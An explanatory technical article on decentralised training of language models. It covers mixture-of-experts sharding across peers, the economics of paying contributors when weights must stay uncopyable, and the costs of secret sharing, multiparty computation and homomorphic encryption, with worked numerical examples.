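Pluralis reported the figures for these runs. Its compute figure for Pluralis-8B, 3.1 × 10²² operations, is plausible, since the rule of thumb gives 2.6 × 10²². Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) offers an outside comparison drawn from more than 100 papers, but it relies mostly on developers' reports rather than its own measurements.

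Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised training runs up to December 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of its estimate for xAI's Grok 4. Pluralis-8B came later but falls below this range, with about half the compute of INTELLECT-1, a Prime Intellect run in which every node held the whole model. If the top of Epoch AI's range is a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, Grok 4 used roughly 20,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B.

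Epoch AI finds that the compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and calculates that decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Pluralis' training compute grew about 19-fold in eight months, from Node0 to Pluralis-8B, but the company supplied much of the hardware for the second run.

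Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last long enough, and thinks bandwidth is a smaller obstacle than finding enough machines. One of its yardsticks is Folding@home, the largest volunteer project of its kind, which simulates proteins. At its peak, Folding@home could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly as many as it took to train GPT-4. At the average speed of Pluralis-8B, the same training would take around 70 years.

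## Placing the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on separate peers

SWARM and Pluralis split a model between its layers. Mixture-of-experts models can also be split within a layer, because each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Alibaba's language model Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per layer (*Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, 2026). If different people hosted different experts, nobody would need to hold them all.

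### Choosing and combining experts

In most mixture-of-experts models, the experts replace the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, and they all share the same attention component. A small network called the gate, or router, scores each expert for each token. The layer then runs the token through the experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs.

Suppose a layer has four experts, which multiply their input by 3, 7, 5 and 1.5, and uses two at a time. For an input of 2, the gate gives them scores of 1.0, −0.5, 2.1 and 0.3, so the layer picks experts 1 and 3. To turn the two scores into shares, it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. This gives 2.72 and 8.17, or shares of 0.25 and 0.75. Expert 1 outputs 6 and expert 3 outputs 10, so the layer's output is:

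0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 10 = 9

Experts 2 and 4 play no part, and the result would be the same if their hosts were offline.

Data centres already spread experts over several GPUs. With four GPUs, each would hold 32 of the 128 experts in a Qwen3 layer, and the system would send every token to the GPUs that hold the experts chosen for it. But tokens have to be sent between GPUs at every mixture-of-experts layer, so this method normally relies on very fast links.

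### Learning@home

Ryabinin and Gusev (2020), in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed placing the experts on volunteers' home computers. They planned for a thousand to a million machines with connections of about 100 Mb/s, and expected 5 to 20% of them to fail at least once a day. Their system, Learning@home, had the trainers and the distributed hash table that SWARM later used.

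With millions of experts, a gate cannot score each one separately, and no participant can keep a full list of who is online. Ryabinin and Gusev therefore arrange the experts in a grid. The gate produces one list of scores for each dimension of the grid, and an expert's score is the sum of the scores at its coordinates. In two dimensions:

score of the expert at (a, b) = g₀(a) + g₁(b)

With a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, the gate can score a million experts by computing only 2,000 numbers. Some cells can stay empty until more volunteers join.

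The hash table stores the network address of each expert's host and, for each row of the grid, a list of occupied cells. In one of the paper's examples, six experts sit at (1,3), (2,1), (2,2), (2,6), (3,2) and (3,5). Suppose a trainer wants two experts, and the gate gives rows 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0.5, 2.0 and 1.5. The trainer keeps rows 2 and 3, looks up their occupied cells and adds the scores for the second coordinate. If those are 0.2 for column 1, 1.0 for column 2, 1.8 for column 5 and 0.4 for column 6, the highest totals are 3.3 for (3,5) and 3.0 for (2,2). The trainer then looks up the addresses of those two experts' hosts and sends the activations there. This shortcut can miss a good expert. The one at (1,3) never gets a full score because the trainer has already dropped row 1.

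In one test, finding the four best experts took about 0.3 seconds with 100 nodes in the hash table and 0.8 seconds with 10,000.

If a chosen expert does not respond in time, the trainer leaves it out and rescales the remaining shares to add up to 1. In the four-expert example, losing expert 3 changes the output from 9 to 6. The result is less accurate, but training can continue. Ryabinin and Gusev expect experts trained this way to develop overlapping skills. If a host leaves permanently, another node can take over its experts by downloading their latest saved weights from the hash table.

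Trainers work on hundreds of batches at once, and an expert updates its weights whenever a gradient arrives. Other batches may have changed the expert by then, making the gradient stale. Ryabinin and Gusev accept these stale updates and argue that they do less harm in a mixture of experts because two inputs rarely use the same experts. If two tokens each used 4 of 256 experts at random, they would share an expert only about 6% of the time. The overlap is larger in practice because gates choose some experts more often than others and a batch contains many tokens.

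The experiments were small. The speed test spread 224 identical blocks over four GTX 1080 gaming GPUs and added artificial delays. Learning@home kept nearly its full speed with delays approaching 200 ms, while ordinary model-parallel training slowed down sharply. A test on three rented machines in the western US, the eastern US and western Europe gave similar results. The learning test used MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, with 64 workers that each took an extra second per batch on average. The delays hurt every model, but they hurt the mixtures much less than an ordinary network, and the largest mixture least. In a further test, each expert failed to respond to a tenth of its requests. Another experiment trained a language model with 256 experts on the small WikiText-2 dataset.

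Reviewers of *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (NeurIPS 2020) at first considered its experiments limited, but the authors' reply persuaded them, according to the published meta-review. Long and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated the approach in practice beyond 257 million weights, and that it does not handle nodes that send false results. In the SWARM paper, Ryabinin and colleagues themselves call the approach limited to certain architectures and say it needs bandwidth of 1 Gb/s or more, ten times what the 2020 plan assumed. SWARM does, however, run on the Hivemind library, which grew out of the 2020 work.

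### Newer systems share more of the model

Recent projects have trained much larger mixtures of experts across separate sites, but they give each site more of the weights to avoid sending activations between sites.

In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) train only some of the experts on each node. They trained a 2-billion-weight model on 16 single-GPU machines and a 7-billion-weight model on four larger machines, and they expanded an existing small model to 9 billion weights. In a controlled comparison of models with a billion weights, their method averaged 50.95% on eight benchmarks, against 50.02% for centralised training. For the 2-billion-weight model, their method needed 35 GB of memory per node instead of 55 GB.

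The method saves memory because each node keeps gradients and optimizer state only for the weights it trains. Every node still stores a full copy of the model, because its tokens may need any expert. It receives the other nodes' updates at regular intervals. The method therefore keeps the weights no more secret than data parallelism does. The machines were connected at 13 to 17 gigabits per second, much faster than home computers.

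*FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) divides the weights further. Each site stores the attention layers, the embeddings and any experts that all tokens use, but only some of the remaining experts. If the gate picks an expert that the site lacks (a "ghost expert"), the site can skip it. In another version, each site's gate chooses only among local experts. Keeping each expert at about four sites gave the best balance between quality and cost. The quality tests used small stand-in models, the smallest with 54 million weights. The figures for 100 billion weights are projections.

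Sani and colleagues also tried reshuffling the experts among sites at random. If each expert were placed at 4 of 16 sites, a site that secretly kept every expert it received would have about 94% of them after ten independent placements, although many of its copies would be old. Fixed placement worked better in their tests and reveals less of the model to each site.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a third arrangement, meant for organisations that want to keep their data private. Each organisation starts with the same public model, freezes it and trains one new expert alongside it on its own data. The experts can then be merged into one model without further joint training. Each organisation holds a complete working model from the start, and whoever merges the experts receives all of them.

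| System | Gate | Attention and embeddings | Experts a participant can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning@home | Every worker | Attention inside the experts in the transformer version, embeddings probably with the trainers | All, through the hash table |
| Zhang and colleagues | Every node | Every node | All |
| Sani and colleagues | Every site, in full or for local experts only | Every site | Those assigned to it, including past ones if it keeps them |
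| *FlexOlmo* | The parts for the public expert and its own | Every data owner | The public expert and its own |

In the last three systems, every participant holds the attention layers and embeddings because every token needs them. These parts are a large share of the model. In the designs of Sani and colleagues, the experts and gates make up about 20% of a model with 150 million weights and just over 60% of one with 26 billion, so each site would hold nearly 40% of the larger model's weights before counting any experts.

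In Learning@home, hosts regularly save their experts' weights to the hash table, which every participant can read, so any of them could collect all the experts. This makes sense for a volunteer project that doesn't need to keep its weights secret. A version that kept them secret would need to store the backups elsewhere and control who takes over an abandoned expert.

An expert's host would see the activations and backward-pass gradients for every token sent to it. As in SWARM, trainers would see the inputs and outputs of parts they do not hold.

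### What a partial set of experts can do

A coalition that holds the shared parts and some of the experts can run the model immediately by restricting the gate to those experts. In the four-expert example, without expert 3 the gate would select experts 1 and 4, and the output would be about 5 instead of 9. The best evidence on how missing experts affect a real language model comes from pruning, in which engineers delete experts to save memory.

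Many models have more experts than they need. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models performed as well in tests with about half their experts removed, and sometimes slightly better with a quarter removed. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports results for heavier pruning of Qwen3-30B-A3B and compares them with those of smaller Qwen3 models that have no separate experts.

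| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with 50% of its experts | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.607 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.561 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with 40% of its experts | 0.546 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with 25% of its experts | 0.429 |

With half its experts, the large model still beats a complete model of 4 billion weights, but with 40% it does worse than one of 1.7 billion. A coalition with only 40% of the experts would therefore do better to download the 1.7-billion-weight model for free.

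*SHAPE* (2026) finds that mathematics, programming and difficult science questions suffer more than other tasks when 40% of the experts are missing, so average scores hide some of the damage. The damage also depends on the model's design. In *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons* (2025), Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, did almost as well with six, but DeepSeek-MoE lost more because its experts are less alike. That method also moves parts of the deleted experts into the remaining ones, which a coalition that never had the deleted experts could not do.

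Pruning results also make a coalition look more capable than it would be, because engineers start with the complete model and choose which experts to delete. That choice matters a lot. In *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026), removing a quarter of Mixtral's experts preserved 98% of the average accuracy under one selection rule and only 63% under another. In one case in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026), removing a quarter of the experts left an average score of 47.3 under a good rule and 30.4 under selection by frequency of use.

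A few experts can be indispensable. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts across its 48 layers. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting three of them raised the model's perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, made it repeat itself and destroyed its ability to reason. Deleting three others raised perplexity only to 8.71. A coalition of peers holding a random half of the experts would have all three critical experts only about one time in eight.

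A weak partial model may still be a good starting point. *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs* (2025) finds that deleting experts mainly damages a model's ability to follow instructions, and that a few worked examples in the prompt or some fine-tuning restore much of the performance. A coalition could also retrain the parts it lacks.

Replicating experts makes it easier for colluding peers to collect them. If four randomly chosen peers host each expert, a coalition with 16% of the peers would hold about half the experts on average, since its chance of missing any given expert is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. Fewer copies would slow the coalition down but would also make the network more likely to lose an expert when hosts leave.

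In a pipeline, a coalition with nine of ten stages cannot run the model as trained, because the stage after the missing one does not get the activations it needs. Learning@home, by contrast, is designed to tolerate missing experts, and the overlap between experts' abilities that helps it keep working when nodes fail would also make a stolen subset more useful. A network could combine the two methods by spreading the experts of each pipeline stage over several nodes and giving that stage's attention layers only to those nodes. A coalition would then need at least one node from every stage, but it still wouldn't need every expert.

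## Why paid collective training depends on weights nobody can copy

Volunteers who train a model together have little reason to hide it from one another. Learning@home, for example, let every participant download the saved experts. Copying becomes a problem when people contribute hardware for profit. Long argued in a 2024 paper that collective training can match the largest commercial models only with such contributors, and that they will join only if nobody can copy the trained model. He calls this arrangement Protocol Learning, where a protocol is a set of rules that the machines follow without a central operator.

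### From the cost of training to secret weights

The argument runs as follows:

1. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more.
2. People won't supply that much computing power for nothing, so they need a return.
3. The return comes from selling access to the finished model.
4. Anyone with a copy of the weights can sell the same access more cheaply, so a leak destroys the return.

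If all this is right, paid collective training needs a model that nobody can copy.

Some companies give away the weights of expensive models. Long regards this as a tactic for firms that are behind and want users, and expects it to end as costs rise.

If the weights leak, someone who copies them could undercut the network that paid for the training, because one data centre can serve the model more cheaply than machines scattered over the internet. Long (2025), in *A Third Path*, adds that the copier could also use the model privately, or quantize it (store the weights with fewer digits) so that it needs less hardware. A company like OpenAI avoids the problem by keeping its weights on servers it controls, but a network has only its participants' machines, and any participant might copy the weights.

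### Credentials instead of a company account

Long defines a "Protocol Model" as one that people who do not trust one another can train together, and whose full set of weights nobody can ever extract. Volunteer projects built on Hivemind aim only for collaborative training, since anyone may take the weights when training ends.

Trainers would earn money through credentials, digital tokens that the network issues in proportion to the computing each trainer contributed. The nodes answer a query only if it comes with a credential. *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, a 2024 essay from Pluralis Research, describes single-use credentials that people can buy and sell. When a customer uses one, the network takes it back and issues a new one to the trainers, who can sell it again. If customers buy a million credentials a month at one cent each, a trainer with 2% of the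 ownership earns $200 a month. The trainer's claim to this money depends entirely on the model being unusable elsewhere, since no contract or court backs it.

Early contributors take more risk because nobody knows yet whether the model will be any good. The essay suggests giving them more ownership, for instance in proportion to the model's loss when they contribute. An hour of GPU time at a loss of 8 would then earn four times as much as an hour at a loss of 2. The model's designers could do the first part of training alone, which would pay them for the design but require them to supply some computing.

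The scheme does not settle who pays to run the model. According to the essay, trainers will host it because its use brings them income, but under the scheme as described, they receive their share whether or not their machines are switched on. Part of the price of using the model would probably have to go to whoever hosts it.

Ownership should also give trainers some reason not to cheat, since false results damage a model they partly own. The network still has to check their work, because someone who owns 0.1% of the model bears a thousandth of the damage and saves the entire cost of the work. Long found no effective way to prove that a node did its share of a large training run, partly because rounding makes the same calculation come out slightly differently on different runs. He suggests spot checks instead, with deposits that nodes lose if they are caught cheating. If faking a result saves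 $1 and the network checks one result in twenty, a deposit of more than $20 makes faking unprofitable on average, but contributors would then need money for the deposit as well as spare hardware.

### How much hardware payment might attract

Long compares three pools of hardware to show that volunteers do not provide enough computing power, but that paying contributors could. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.

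| Pool | Computing power | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak, March 2020 | 1.2 exaFLOPS | Not stated |
| 350,000 H100 GPUs that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 | About 350 exaFLOPS | 0.24 GW |
| Bitcoin mining, 2022 | Not comparable | 17.12 GW on average |

Folding@home peaked at over two million devices, when many people wanted to help research the virus that causes COVID-19. Meta's planned purchases still came to nearly 300 times as much computing power. This comparison somewhat overstates Meta's lead, because its figure is a theoretical maximum for lower-precision arithmetic, while the Folding@home figure is for full-precision arithmetic. A fairer comparison would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

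Bitcoin miners, who are paid, drew about 70 times the 0.24 GW that Meta's GPUs would draw. The Bitcoin estimate is uncertain, ranging from roughly 11 to 23 GW, but even the low end is far above Meta's figure. This is good evidence that a payment rule can bring together an enormous amount of privately owned equipment without a central buyer.

The scale of mining is much weaker evidence about training. Long compares watts because mining involves none of the arithmetic that FLOPS measure, and miners mostly use chips that can only mine. A network would need about 25 million H100s to draw the same power. Mining also suits strangers unusually well because miners barely need to communicate, anyone can check their results almost instantly, and they receive a currency they can sell the same day. A trainer needs a decent connection and enough memory for a shard, produces work that is hard to check,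 and receives a share in a model that may never find customers.

GPU owners can also earn money elsewhere, so the network would have to outbid other buyers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, and that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. A purchase planned for 2024 therefore understates what a network would now have to match.

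Long points out that data centres could also join a network if it paid better than their own projects. That would make hardware easier to find, but a few large owners would then control many of the nodes. The public runs so far can't show how many people ownership would attract. Pluralis itself supplied much of the hardware for Pluralis-8B, and Avraham and colleagues claim only that their system opens "a path" to economic sustainability.

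### The excludability ratio in dollars

Economists call a product excludable if its seller can deny it to people who don't pay. The excludability ratio measures this by dividing the cost of an equivalent copy by the cost of training the model in the network. Long and colleagues count a copy as equivalent if it comes within a chosen tolerance of the original on some measure of performance, such as half a point of perplexity.

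If a network spends $500 million on training and a copier would have to spend $5 million running nodes to collect the shards, copying costs 1% as much as training. This ratio can vary widely.

| Way of getting an equivalent model | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Train it again from the public code and data | $500 million | 1 |
| Collect all the shards, then retrain them with 60% of the original compute because they do not fit together | $305 million | 0.61 |
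| Collect most of the shards and train the missing parts with 10% of the original compute | $55 million | 0.11 |
| Collect all the shards from a network that does nothing to stop this | $5 million | 0.01 |

The 60% comes from an experiment by Long and colleagues on a model with about a billion weights. The other costs are assumptions made for this example.

The ratio covers every way of copying, including ones nobody has tried, so testing one method can establish an upper limit on the ratio but not a lower one. Long and colleagues overlook this when they write that the ratio "does not fall below 0.6" under their scheme. Their experiment measured the cost of one way of copying, and a cheaper one may exist.

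### Whether a ratio of 0.1 is enough

Long and colleagues consider a ratio above 0.1 "very likely to still be out of the reach" of individual attackers and coalitions, because a tenth of an enormous amount of compute is still enormous. This is true for hobbyists, but whether an attacker can afford to copy a model depends on the cost in dollars, not the ratio. At 0.1, a $10 million model costs $1 million to copy and a $1 billion model costs $100 million, which some companies and many states could afford.

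A copier could also obtain the hardware. If a training run kept 350,000 H100s busy for 100 days, a copier at a ratio of 0.1 would need 35,000 for the same time. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s. That cluster could finish the copy in about seven months.

Whether a company would want to copy the model depends on profit. Suppose the network in the example expects to earn $600 million from its model after the costs of serving it. At a ratio of 0.1, a copy costs $50 million, so a rival who could capture a tenth of those earnings would come out $10 million ahead. If a model earns roughly what it cost to train, copying is unprofitable only when the ratio exceeds the share of the earnings that a copier could take. A copier with a cheaper data centre might take far more than a tenth. Long and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that the network's ability to profit suffers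 severely if someone can afford that fraction of the training cost but not all of it.

The figure of 0.1 looks better after accounting for time, because a copier who needs months of retraining gets a model that has already lost some of its value. The copier may also face lawsuits. However, a state may want the model for reasons other than profit, and a single successful copier can permanently end the network's monopoly by publishing the weights, which anyone can then copy for free.

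### What customers would pay

A model whose weights stay secret still has to compete with free ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists newer estimates for particular skills, including a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026.

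These averages may not match what customers experience. The AI newsletter Interconnects objects that such measures test models in simple set-ups rather than in the coding tools they were built to work with. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

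A network whose model matched the best closed ones would therefore have perhaps four to seven months to charge for something that free models can't do. After that, customers could run an equally good free model in a data centre. A network whose model started out behind the free ones would have no such period. Collective training is currently in this second position. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. That is roughly 200 times the compute used to train Pluralis-8B.

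Long answers that companies will stop giving their models away. The record since 2024 is mixed. Meta, whose Llama models are his main example, offered Muse Spark only through its own service in April 2026, but Moonshot and Z.ai released strong open-weight models the same month. In *A Third Path*, Long also warns that cheap models need not mean healthy competition, since Standard Oil sold kerosene at falling prices and still ended up with a monopoly. That may be a reason to want an alternative, but falling prices would also reduce the income of the alternative's trainers.

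The network also has a slower product to sell. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every stage before work on the next can begin. With ten stages and 50 milliseconds of network delay between them, the delay alone adds up to about half a second per token. Long reports that Petals, a system for running models on volunteers' machines, reached 6 tokens per second with a model of 70 billion weights. That is roughly reading speed, which may be fast enough for a chat, but generating a program of 10,000 tokens would take nearly half an hour.

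A network can serve many customers at once, so its total output can be high even if each answer is slow. Some contributors already own their GPUs and might accept less than a data centre has to charge. Overnight jobs don't need fast answers, and some customers may pay extra for a model that no company can withdraw. If serving capacity stays as scarce as Epoch AI suggests, prices could also stay high for all providers, though the network's contributors would then want more money for their hardware. These seem like niche markets, too small to repay hundreds of millions of dollars.

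### Paying contributors without selling access

Contributors could earn a return from a model that anyone can copy if someone other than the model's customers paid them. So the easiest step to dispute is the one from "contributors need a return" to "the return must come from selling access".

The simplest alternative is to pay contributors a fixed rate for each verified unit of computing. Pluralis Research objects that the designers would have to raise all the money in advance, that small payments across borders are slow and expensive, and that contributors on a fixed rate would not care whether the model is good. The first objection is serious, since Pluralis raised $7.6 million in its first large funding round, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier model. The other two are weaker. A network that can issue tradable credentials could presumably also pay in an existing digital currency,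 and someone with a tiny share of a model has little more reason to care about its quality than someone on a fixed rate.

Grants have already paid for at least one large public model, BLOOM. About 1,000 researchers from more than 70 countries designed it, trained it in 117 days for about €3 million, and released everything. Pluralis Research objects that funders end up choosing the direction of the research, pay only once, and may not have enough computing power for larger models. These are good reasons to want another source of money, but they don't show that grants can't work.

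Customers could also pay in advance. Fifty companies might each pledge $10 million towards a $500 million model, with training to start only if the pledges cover the cost. The trainers would be paid as they worked, so a later leak would not hurt them. But each company would prefer to let the others pay, particularly if the weights would be public anyway. The method therefore suits a small group of buyers who each need the model badly enough to pay their part. It also moves the risk of a disappointing model from the trainers to the buyers.

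Finally, the network could publish the weights under a licence that requires commercial users to pay. Epoch AI lists several models whose published weights already carry conditions, including Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B. A licence would work best against large companies that sell access openly, which are also the copiers most able to afford a tenth of the training cost. It would do little about private use or sellers in countries where the courts won't enforce it. Somebody would also have to own the rights and bring lawsuits, so the network would need the kind of central organisation that Long wants to avoid.

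## Why a shard is not a secret share, and what real secrecy costs

A network that sells access to its model has to keep the weights from the people whose machines store them. Adi Shamir and George Blakley solved a related problem in 1979 when they independently invented secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces that reveal nothing until someone has enough of them. Sharding a model also leaves no participant with the whole, but each shard is a readable part of the model.

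### Shamir's scheme

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The scheme uses arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2. A dealer takes a line that starts at the secret and has a random slope, here 3:

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

Each person gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 2) or (3, 5). The secret is the value at x = 0, which nobody gets.

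The person with (1, 10) knows only that the secret plus the slope makes 10. A secret of 0 fits a slope of 10, a secret of 4 fits a slope of 6, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. The dealer chose the slope at random, so all 11 secrets remain equally likely, no matter how much computing power the person has.

With a second share, (2, 2), the slope must be 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, and the secret is 10 − 3 = 7. To require t people instead of two, the dealer uses a curve of degree t − 1, which takes t points to determine.

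The holders can also refresh their shares without changing the secret. If they add 5x to the line, the shares become (1, 4), (2, 1) and (3, 9), and any two still give 7. An old share, (1, 10), combined with a new one, (2, 1), gives 8 instead of 7. A thief therefore has to collect enough shares between two refreshes. The morphing that Long and colleagues propose is meant to make old and new shards incompatible in a similar way, but each shard would still consist of usable weights.

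### What a shard reveals

In the toy network, the node with the third layer stores its weight as the ordinary number 0.5, because it has to multiply its input by that number. Someone with nine shards of a ten-stage model has about nine tenths of the weights, whereas nine shares in a Shamir scheme that requires ten reveal nothing about the secret.

This secrecy takes up space, because each share is as large as the secret. If ten people shared a model of 70 billion weights this way, each would store 70 billion numbers, whereas a node in a ten-stage pipeline stores about 7 billion. *PriFFT* (2025) fine-tunes language models on secret shares and uses 64 bits per number. At that size, each person would store 560 GB, four times the size of the entire model at 2 bytes per weight.

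### Completing a model from some of its layers

Because shards contain real weights, a coalition missing some shards can train replacements. It puts its layers in order, fills the gaps with new layers, and freezes the layers it already has, so that training on ordinary data changes only the new ones.

Suppose a coalition has the toy network's first, second and fourth weights, which are 2, 3 and 4, but lacks the third, w. The training data give 10 as the right output for an input of 1. The network's output for that input is 2 × 3 × w × 4 = 24w, so training moves w towards 10/24, or about 0.42. The coalition has not recovered the original weight of 0.5, but its model fits this example better than the original did.

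Each transformer layer adds its output to the activations it receives. The coalition can therefore fill in a missing middle stage with new layers that add nothing at first, so activations pass through unchanged, and then train those layers.

Freezing layers also reduces the compute needed to train on each token. Of the usual six operations per weight per token, two are for the forward pass, two for the signal sent back and two for the weight's own gradient. A frozen layer skips the last two. If every layer before it is also frozen, it can skip the backward signal too, leaving only the two for the forward pass. For a model with ten equal stages, the training compute per token is as follows.

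| Missing stage | Operations, with one weight per stage | Compared with full training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 + 9 × 4 = 42 | 70% |
| Fifth | 4 × 2 + 6 + 5 × 4 = 34 | 57% |
| Tenth | 9 × 2 + 6 = 24 | 40% |

The memory savings are larger, because a frozen weight needs only 2 of the 16 bytes Mehta counts per weight. If the coalition is missing one stage of a 70-billion-weight model, it needs about 238 GB instead of 1,120 GB, not counting activations.

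Most of the savings in compute would have to come from training on less text. If the new stage could be trained on 5% of the original tokens, completing the model would take 2 to 3.5% of the original compute. If it needed half the tokens, completing the model would take 20 to 35%.

Long and colleagues list this attack as a threat. They call the required fraction of the original training compute α, which is then also the excludability ratio, but they do not measure it. Their figure of 60% for retraining mismatched shards comes from a harder problem, because neighbouring layers did not fit together anywhere in the model. A coalition with nine of ten stages from the same moment has long runs of layers that do fit. The pruning results for mixtures of experts also favour the coalition, but they are weak evidence about replacing a whole stage, because pruning leaves part of every layer in place.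 The coalition would probably need far less than 60%, but how much less is unknown.

The position of the missing layers also affects how much compute it takes to replace them. The outside participants in Pluralis-8B held only the middle 20 of its 32 layers, so they would have had to backpropagate through all 20 to train a new first stage. Each token would have taken about 79% as much compute as in full training. By this measure, Pluralis chose well when it kept both ends of the model to itself.

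### Multiparty computation

Secret sharing protects a model in storage, but anyone who reassembles the weights to answer a query can copy them. Multiparty computation (MPC) avoids reassembly by computing directly on the shares.

Many MPC systems use a simpler kind of sharing, in which the shares add up to the secret. To add two shared numbers, each party just adds its own shares, but multiplying them takes more work. The standard method, which *SecureRouter* (2026) describes, uses a "Beaver triple", which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. The parties receive shares of all three in advance.

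Suppose the weight w is 3 and the input x is 2, again modulo 11.

| Number | First party's share | Second party's share | Sum modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Input x | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Random a | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Random b | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| c = ab | 9 | 5 | 3 |

Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and its share of b from its share of x. The two then exchange the results and learn that w − a = 10 and x − b = 4. This tells them nothing about w or x, because they do not know a or b. But it lets them use the identity

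wx = c + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b).

The first party calculates 9 + 10 × 7 + 4 × 1 + 10 × 4 = 123, which is 2 modulo 11. The second leaves out the last term, because it should be counted only once, and gets 5 + 10 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 37, which is 4 modulo 11. The values 2 and 4 are shares of 6, the correct product, and neither party knows the weight, the input or the product. They need a fresh triple for the next multiplication.

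The same method works for whole matrices. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running transformers on hidden data. According to the review, a matrix multiplication needs only one exchange between the parties once the random numbers are in place. Other steps, such as the softmax in attention, need many exchanges and account for most of the overhead.

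MPC protects a secret only if the colluding parties are too few to reconstruct it. Of the 62 systems, 55 also assume that every party follows the rules and only tries to learn from what it sees. Most of the designs are for two or three parties, such as a bank and a hospital, rather than a thousand strangers. If the network gave its shares to a small committee, an attacker would need to bribe or impersonate only a few members. If reconstructing the secret required 500 of 1,000 nodes, ten colluding nodes would learn nothing, but hundreds would have to take part in every calculation.

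Das and colleagues used published measurements to project what it would cost to generate one token with a larger model.

| System and method | 7 to 13 billion weights, published | 70 billion weights, projected | Traffic per token at 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties and a dealer | 23–38 seconds | About 2 minutes | 58 GB, plus 1.4 TB of keys per query |
| PUMA: three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 21 GB |
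| BumbleBee: two parties, MPC with homomorphic encryption | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 18 GB |
| NEXUS: homomorphic encryption, one query at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | Not stated |

An unprotected model of this size takes tens of milliseconds per token. The measurements in the table rest on different assumptions, so they show the scale of the problem but not which system is best. SIGMA's times, for example, leave out the time spent preparing its keys. Das and colleagues could directly compare only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems. They also find that the largest model in conventional tests has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024.

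The PUMA measurements come from a 20-gigabit-per-second local network. At 100 megabits per second, the traffic alone in the first three systems would take 24 to 77 minutes per token with a 70-billion-weight model. Faster connections would not remove all of the delay. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that MPC made small neural networks 50 to 200 times slower on a laptop even with no network traffic.

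These figures are also for an easier problem. In much of this research, a company hides its weights from customers but can read them itself. In a network where nobody may read the weights, they must be secret-shared too, which adds overhead when multiplying by them.

Training would be much harder still. The *PriFFT* experiments freeze the main body of each language model and train only small components that turn its output into an answer. To keep a model secret from the start, a network would have to train entirely on shares, beginning with random weights that nobody had seen. PUMA needs 2.1 GB of traffic per token for a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, the forward pass alone for Pluralis-8B's 500 billion training tokens would generate about a billion terabytes. Processing many tokens together might reduce this, but the backward pass would add to it.

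### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 55. This turns 2 into 8 and 3 into 27. Multiplying 8 by 27 gives 216, which leaves a remainder of 51, and 51 is also the encryption of 6. The computer has multiplied 2 by 3 without the decryption key.

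This toy scheme can only multiply. Fully homomorphic schemes can both add and multiply, which is enough to approximate a whole neural network. But they allow only a limited number of multiplications before the computer has to reset the limit, so it must regularly run a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping.

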